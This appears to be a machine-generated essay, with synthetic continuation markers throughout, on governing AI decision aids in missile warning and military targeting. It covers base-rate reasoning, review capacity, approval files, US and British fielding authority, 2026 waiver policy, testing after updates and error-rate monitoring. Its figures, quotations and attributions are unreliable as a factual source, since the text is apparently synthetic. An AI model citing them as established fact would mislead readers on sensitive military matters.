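Missile defence is the best case for acting on unchecked advice. Residents of Sderot, an Israeli town beside Gaza, have about 15 seconds to reach shelter once a rocket siren sounds. A missed warning can be deadly even for well-equipped forces. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in a command post in Kuwait. Radar had not detected it and no alarm sounded, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). About 20 minutes earlier, a loudspeaker had announced it was safe to leave the bunkers.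 The account mentions no AI, but an all-clear is also a recommendation that people act on, for example by taking off their helmets.

Firing an interceptor by mistake can do more harm than sounding a siren by mistake, as the Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 showed. A commander can authorise quick fire against objects that fly like ballistic missiles in a defined area, but require a human check for anything that could be an aircraft.

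Officers have very little time to check a warning of nuclear attack, and a mistake could be catastrophic. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a GAO report, describes how data from a test scenario entered the live American warning system in November 1979 and looked like a mass attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found nothing. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused further false alarms. In September 1983, as David Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet satellites reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently caused the false alarm.

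A calculation shows why a better detector would not solve this. Suppose warning software never misses an attack and raises a false alarm on only one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, an alarm has about a 1% chance of being real:

0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 1%

If someone in a severe crisis put the daily chance of attack at one in 1,000, the same alarm would have about a 91% chance of being real. That chance depends mainly on a political judgement about the enemy's intentions, for which there are no test data. Even the false-alarm rate is nearly impossible to prove. By the rule for trials without a failure, testers would need about 30,000 days, or 82 years, of normal operation without a false alarm.

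Waiting is also less dangerous than it looks, at least for a state with missile submarines, which could retaliate after an attack. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment is valuable, but it doesn't give those people more time to decide. Petrov's judgement was useful because he had a reason to doubt the warning on his screen and did not have to fire anything.

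### What a commander can decide beforehand

A commander who will have no time to think during an attack can write rules in advance. These might allow an alert to sound sirens automatically but block any strike on a building whose record nobody has checked for a year. The alerts before the Minab strike were a weak rule of this kind, since commanders could set them aside. The software could instead withhold the target until a named senior officer overrides the block and gives a written reason. No set of rules will cover every case, so an officer will sometimes be right to override one, but a rule that is routinely overridden has stopped working.

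The staff also needs to limit the number of nominations, based on its capacity to check them. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, ten reviewers with nine productive hours each can handle 180 targets a day. A commander who wants 1,000 a day needs 56 reviewers, or has to accept that most targets will not be properly checked. A limit will delay some lawful strikes, so the staff should keep part of its capacity free for urgent ones.

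Some targets will still appear too late to verify, and the commander can set a default of not striking them. This is a little stricter than the law, which requires only feasible checks, although Human Rights Watch (2026) points out that attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Under this default, some launchers will escape and fire. Commanders may reasonably make an exception for an enemy who is shooting at their troops, because the shooting is strong evidence of what the target is. The default should not extend to sounding sirens or sending people to shelters, because doing nothing is more dangerous in those cases.

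A second source of evidence makes fast action safer only if it is independent of the first. If five reviewers consult the same outdated record, nearly every error in it gets through, and their agreement makes everyone more confident. This seems to be what happened at Minab. A second language model that summarises the same database would not help either. A new satellite image, a public map or a call to the analyst who noticed the wall in 2019 would have helped.

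Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, a Russian account of a Bloomberg report, adds that the command brought in new public data on where civilians are and made dozens of changes to Maven, though some officials privately think a repeat is still likely. The new data are the most promising change because they can contradict the old database. To check whether they do, testers can take schools, clinics and markets that the database wrongly lists as military, run them through the whole process at wartime speed, and count how many reach the commander as targets.

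## Deciding to field a system and watching it afterwards

Somebody has to approve a decision-support system before a headquarters relies on it. The approval should cover particular uses rather than the whole product, because ordering a strike requires far more certainty than taking a second look.

### What the person who signs should have

For the launcher detector described earlier, the approver's file might contain:

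| Part of the file | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Marking possible launchers in daytime desert images for an analyst to examine. No use in towns, and no strike on the detector's output alone |
| Test results by condition | In desert, 372 of 400 launchers reached the analyst in time. No results for forest, snow or night |
| Known failures | Misses many launchers under nets, and confuses fuel trucks with launchers in haze |
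| User training | Analysts study 50 of its past mistakes, then have to catch similar ones in new images |
| Monitoring plan | A second team checks 200 recommendations a week, and 20 errors trigger a review |
| Withdrawal | The duty officer can switch it off at any hour, and the staff then search images by hand |

If the file has no test results for a use, the approver should forbid that use until testers have some. The software can enforce some of these limits, for example by drawing no boxes inside town boundaries. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), requires measures that limit how a system can behave. These may restrict where and when it works, and for which functions.

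Kapusta and colleagues propose building such a file around explicit claims, each with its evidence attached. One claim might be that analysts catch at least half of the detector's false alarms when they have 90 seconds for each. The approver can then quickly see which claims lack evidence. A programme office could still fill the file with favourable results, so someone outside the programme should try to refute each claim.

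Withdrawing a system is harder than writing a plan to withdraw it. If the roughly 20 people in a Maven targeting cell lost their software, they could handle only a small fraction of the targets by hand, so the plan also has to include how many targets the commander would give up. JSP 936 calls for training with difficult cases that force users back to older methods. Such training would also give the commander a realistic estimate of how many targets to give up.

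### Who decides in the United States

In the United States, several officials share responsibility for testing and fielding a system. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) explains that one Pentagon office oversees developmental tests and another, DOT&E, oversees operational tests. By law, DOT&E must approve the operational test plans of every major acquisition programme. It judges whether the tests were adequate, but acquisition officials decide whether to buy and field the system.

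Software also needs an authority to operate, which is permission to run on a particular network. Courtney (2026), a US Navy officer, writes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that getting one routinely takes three to six months or longer, and that the Army's permission for a headquarters network does not extend to devices in the field. Each service also sets its own standard of evidence, including sample sizes and which attacks to test, and none has to accept another's results.

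A strength of this division is that the law gives one tester a role that the programme office cannot remove. But a commander may see that a system has security permission and assume that somebody has also checked its recommendations.

### Britain and NATO

In Britain, JSP 936 uses a system's risk rating to determine who decides whether to field it. The rating combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Critical risks go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, in exceptional cases, a minister. Major risks go to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. Individual commands and agencies can approve moderate and minor risks.

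It also assumes that the safeguards work as intended, which is a weakness for systems that advise people. A project team could rate a target-nominating program as a moderate risk because an analyst checks every nomination, and a command could then approve it locally. But the approver needs to find out whether analysts catch the errors at wartime speed. The directive partly guards against this by singling out AI involved in the use of force for special attention.

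Each command and agency must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who ensures that somebody is accountable for each system. When a system moves from its developers to a fighting command, the receiving command's officer must understand and accept the risk. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) says these officers do not test, certify or deploy anything themselves, and describes the work as "at a formative stage". The directive's cover note calls the directive an aiming point, because many of the supporting tools did not exist yet. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the ministry's Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook for developers.

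Each NATO member decides which systems its own forces will use. The alliance has agreed principles for responsible use, and the UK Ministry of Defence wrote in 2024 that a NATO review board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. A common standard would help most when one country's staff act on a target that another country's software nominated. Until there is one, each country has to judge its allies' systems for itself. Under JSP 936, British officers must satisfy themselves that foreign AI meets British policy before British forces use it.

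### The American change of 2026

On 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) issued a strategy for an "AI-first" force. The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to fast fielding, and sets up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. It requires the department's chief AI office to arrange for the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release, and makes deployment within that time a primary criterion for future model purchases.

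The board cannot waive DOT&E's approval of test plans for major programmes, because Congress requires it. It also cannot waive the 2026 defence act, which, as Courtney describes, orders the department to set up a team to write performance standards and test procedures for AI models. But DoD Manual 5000.101 is a departmental rule, so the board could presumably waive the manual's requirement for an independent test dataset, unless a statute also requires one. The strategy doesn't require the board to publish its waivers, so outsiders may never learn which test rules it has waived.

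The strategy also changes how the department measures success. The AI office must report every month on how fast its leading projects deploy, and future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. But use can rise while accuracy falls, for example if analysts under pressure start approving whatever the screen shows.

President Trump signed a broader order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June. It replaces a Biden administration memorandum and tells agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay". It also requires testing, and gives the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until early October, to submit standard test methods for review. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious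 governance to fast adoption.

Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office responsible for making AI reliable and provides no money for the work. This is largely fair, although the memorandum does say who must write the test methods. They also say that it requires new models to be deployed within a month, but the 30-day deadline comes from the January strategy and is not in the memorandum's public text.

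### The case for moving faster

Slow approval can do harm. Suppose the current detector finds 80% of launchers, a new one finds 90%, and 50 launchers appear in the images each week. A six-month wait for permission means about 130 more missed launchers. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, quotes Hegseth saying that the department now treats barriers in testing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Kane and Chaudhry, who criticize the strategy, accept part of this argument and write that the removal of many of the old barriers was long overdue.

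Supporters also argue that people learn about a system by using it. The strategy calls for giving operators AI, collecting their feedback within days and updating quickly. Analysts might notice in their first week that the detector marks grain silos as launchers, a fault no tester had thought to look for. The British directive also accepts that the ministry must "learn by doing".

The American strategy's claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" covers military AI in general, but the strategy includes no evidence that it holds for advice on whom to strike. It may hold for a tool that drafts supply reports, since an officer can correct a bad draft the next morning.

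### The case against

The figure of 130 missed launchers in the example depends on the new detector being better, which only a test can show. People also blame testing for delays that it only reveals. GAO found that programmes often begin with unrealistic expectations, which prove wrong when tests expose the faults.

Learning by use works only when users find out that they were wrong. A company that changes its website can see within hours whether customers buy less, but a military staff may never find out that it struck the wrong house. Even if it does, the people in the house have already been injured or killed.

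*Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the January strategy, argues that waivers turn oversight from a baseline into "a negotiable exception". It adds that the department is losing the acquisition staff who would need to judge when a waiver is safe. Waiving a rule can be sensible if an expert knows which risk it was meant to reduce, but it's risky if that expert has left.

Testers' workload is growing too. According to Kane and Chaudhry, on 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of vendors approved to provide frontier models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. If each vendor released four new models a year, testers would have to evaluate one about every 11 days. Kane and Chaudhry add that haste may be self-defeating, because operators will learn to distrust, and then bypass, a model whose failures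 nobody has identified.

A uniform 30-day goal is therefore a poor rule. Automated tests of a new language model can finish overnight, so 30 days is enough for uses where people can easily find and correct mistakes. Target nomination should wait for a proper trial with analysts, which may take three months. Courtney recommends a tiered certification pathway, which would let services accept low-risk models quickly. He points out that the Barrier Removal Board deals with obstacles one at a time, after they arise. A standing pathway could save more time than waivers while keeping the tests that matter most.

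### What the auditors found

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop functions that the law does not require and to cut its civilian staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorised civilian posts before and after:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
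| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. Even with the shorter list, each authorised post in January 2026 covered nearly four programmes, up from about three before the cuts. GAO notes that several factors shortened the list, so the staff cuts may not explain all of the fall. The list also includes ships, aircraft and missiles, and the totals don't show how many AI-enabled systems lost oversight.

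GAO also asks whether Congress should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee classified programmes and those on a faster acquisition route called the middle tier. This matters for decision aids because a system on a fast route could otherwise reach its users without any DOT&E review.

Another small office promotes the department's principles for responsible AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI remained unfinished in April. The council through which the armed services share their experience did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during the gap.

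Officials from six of the ten AI projects in the same October audit told GAO that their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, KJZZ reports. Most projects had taken at least first steps toward the principles, which are non-binding guidance. But three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their system. When the people building a system don't know this, there is a good chance that nobody has budgeted for monitoring.

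The Pentagon agreed to fix the staffing and give the council a charter, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. KJZZ reports that the Pentagon had done neither by 22 October. Officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the AI office was restructuring.

### What to retest after an update

An update can improve a model's average and still make it more dangerous. Suppose the old detector found 376 of 400 launchers and the new one finds 380. Forty of the launchers stood under nets, and the comparison looks like this:

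| Launchers | Old version found | New version found |
|---|---|---|
| In the open (360) | 344 | 358 |
| Under nets (40) | 32 | 22 |
| All (400) | 376 | 380 |

The overall score rose by one percentage point, while recall for launchers under nets fell from 80% to 55%. Analysts who had learned from experience to trust the detector on nets would now miss more launchers. Testers should therefore run both versions on the same images and look at every case where the results differ.

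Repeating every test after every update would take too long. The type of change can show where to start:

| Change | Tests to repeat first |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Results by condition, attack tests, then a trial with users |
| New score at which the detector flags an object | False alarms, missed cases and the analysts' workload |
| Different computer or compressed model | The whole system on that equipment |
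| New sensor or data source | The whole system, and whether confidence scores still match results |
| New screen layout or style of explanation | A trial with users, including planted errors |
| New region or enemy tactics | Results in those conditions, and the list of permitted uses |

JSP 936 requires developers to involve users in testing software updates and retrained systems. It also warns that fast release cycles can let faults build up, because engineers may be writing the next version while testers are still checking the last one.

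Testers also need to know when a system has changed. A vendor that runs a model on its own servers could alter it overnight. NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify a system on which forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement may help testers more than the directive's general calls for reliability, provided that the contracts define "materially". Otherwise, a vendor might consider a small retraining immaterial even if it causes the model to make errors on buses instead of trucks.

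A simple precaution is to run the new version beside the old one for a few weeks, showing users only the old version's advice while testers study where the two disagree. If the new version later fails, the staff can return to the old one, as long as the vendor still supplies it. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic shows that a contract dispute can make a model unavailable, so a fallback from the same vendor may be lost too.

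### A rule for the weekly error count

Suppose tests suggest that 5% of the detector's recommendations in service will be wrong. Each week, a second team draws 200 recommendations at random and checks them against better evidence, such as a later image. The team should expect 10 errors, but chance will push the count up and down. The usual size of that variation, the standard deviation, is

√(200 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 3.1

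A common rule in quality control sets the limit at three standard deviations above the expected count. That gives 10 + 9.2, or 19.2, so 20 errors trigger a review. How often that happens depends on the true error rate:

| True error rate | Expected errors | Chance of 20 or more in a week |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 0.3% |
| 7% | 14 | 7% |
| 10% | 20 | 53% |
| 15% | 30 | 98% |

If nothing has changed, the rule raises a false alarm about once in seven years. If the error rate doubles, the rule has about a 90% chance of triggering a review within three weeks. A lower limit of 15 would catch problems sooner but cause a needless review about once every three months. The extra reviews may be worthwhile when the recommendations can lead to strikes.

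The rule is slow to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7%. Adding up four weeks of checks helps, because chance affects the error rate less in a larger sample. At a true rate of 5%, the team should expect 40 errors in 800 checks, and a limit of 55 would produce a false alarm in about 1% of four-week periods. At a true rate of 7%, the same limit would trigger a review more than half the time.

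A total can also hide a failure in one condition. If 10 of the 200 recommendations come from night images and all 10 are wrong, the expected total is only 19.5 errors, so the alarm might not sound. The team should set a separate limit for each important condition. For 10 night images, four errors would be enough to raise the alarm, since at a 5% error rate that many would occur by chance only about once in 1,000 weeks. Some errors, such as nominating a school as a target, should trigger a review even if they happen only once.

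The count also depends on how many errors the checkers notice. If they notice only 60%, a true error rate of 10% will produce a count of about 12, and nobody will act. A suspiciously low count therefore deserves attention too. At a true rate of 5%, a count of two or fewer should occur in only about one week in 400, so it may mean that the checkers have stopped looking carefully.

During a review, the staff should suspend the detector's most dangerous permitted uses. They can then check whether the errors share a cause, such as an update, a dirty sensor or a new decoy. If a system in operation behaves outside acceptable limits, JSP 936 requires the command to take it out of use entirely until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

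### How staffs learn what really happened

All of this requires someone to find out whether a recommendation was right. After a strike, a staff can look at drone video and satellite images, listen to enemy communications, or send troops to the site. Later evidence may come from prisoners, captured documents, journalists, aid workers and the families of the dead.

Much of this evidence never arrives. A burning fuel truck can look much like a burning launcher from above. The enemy may control the ground, remove the wreckage or lie about the dead. The drone that could have stayed to look may have left for the next target. Officers also have little incentive to search for proof that their own strike was a mistake.

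Targets whose true identity is never learned can affect the error rate more than the known ones. Suppose a staff strikes 200 recommended targets and later learns the truth about 60, and three of those were wrong. The error rate among the known cases is 5%. The rate for all 200 would be 1.5% if the other 140 were all right and 71.5% if they were all wrong, though neither extreme is likely. The 5% is a good estimate only if the 60 resemble the rest, and they probably don't, because it is easier to identify a vehicle in open desert than a person under a roof.

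Rejected recommendations are even harder to judge. If an analyst deletes the box that the system drew around a real launcher, and the launcher then drives away, the record will show a correctly rejected false alarm. Warnings are also hard to judge. An enemy who sees a base prepare for an attack may call the attack off, and the staff may then count a correct warning as a false one.

A headquarters can reduce these gaps by choosing cases for follow-up before anyone knows how they will turn out. It might pick 20 recommendations at random each week, including some that analysts rejected, and reserve drone time to examine them. A team that did not approve the strikes should judge the results and record a case as "unknown" when the evidence is too weak.

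The headquarters should also save each image, the model's version and score, and the name of the person who accepted or rejected the recommendation. If a family proves two years later that a strike hit the wrong house, investigators can find out which version of the model marked the house, what the analyst saw, and which other targets that version marked.
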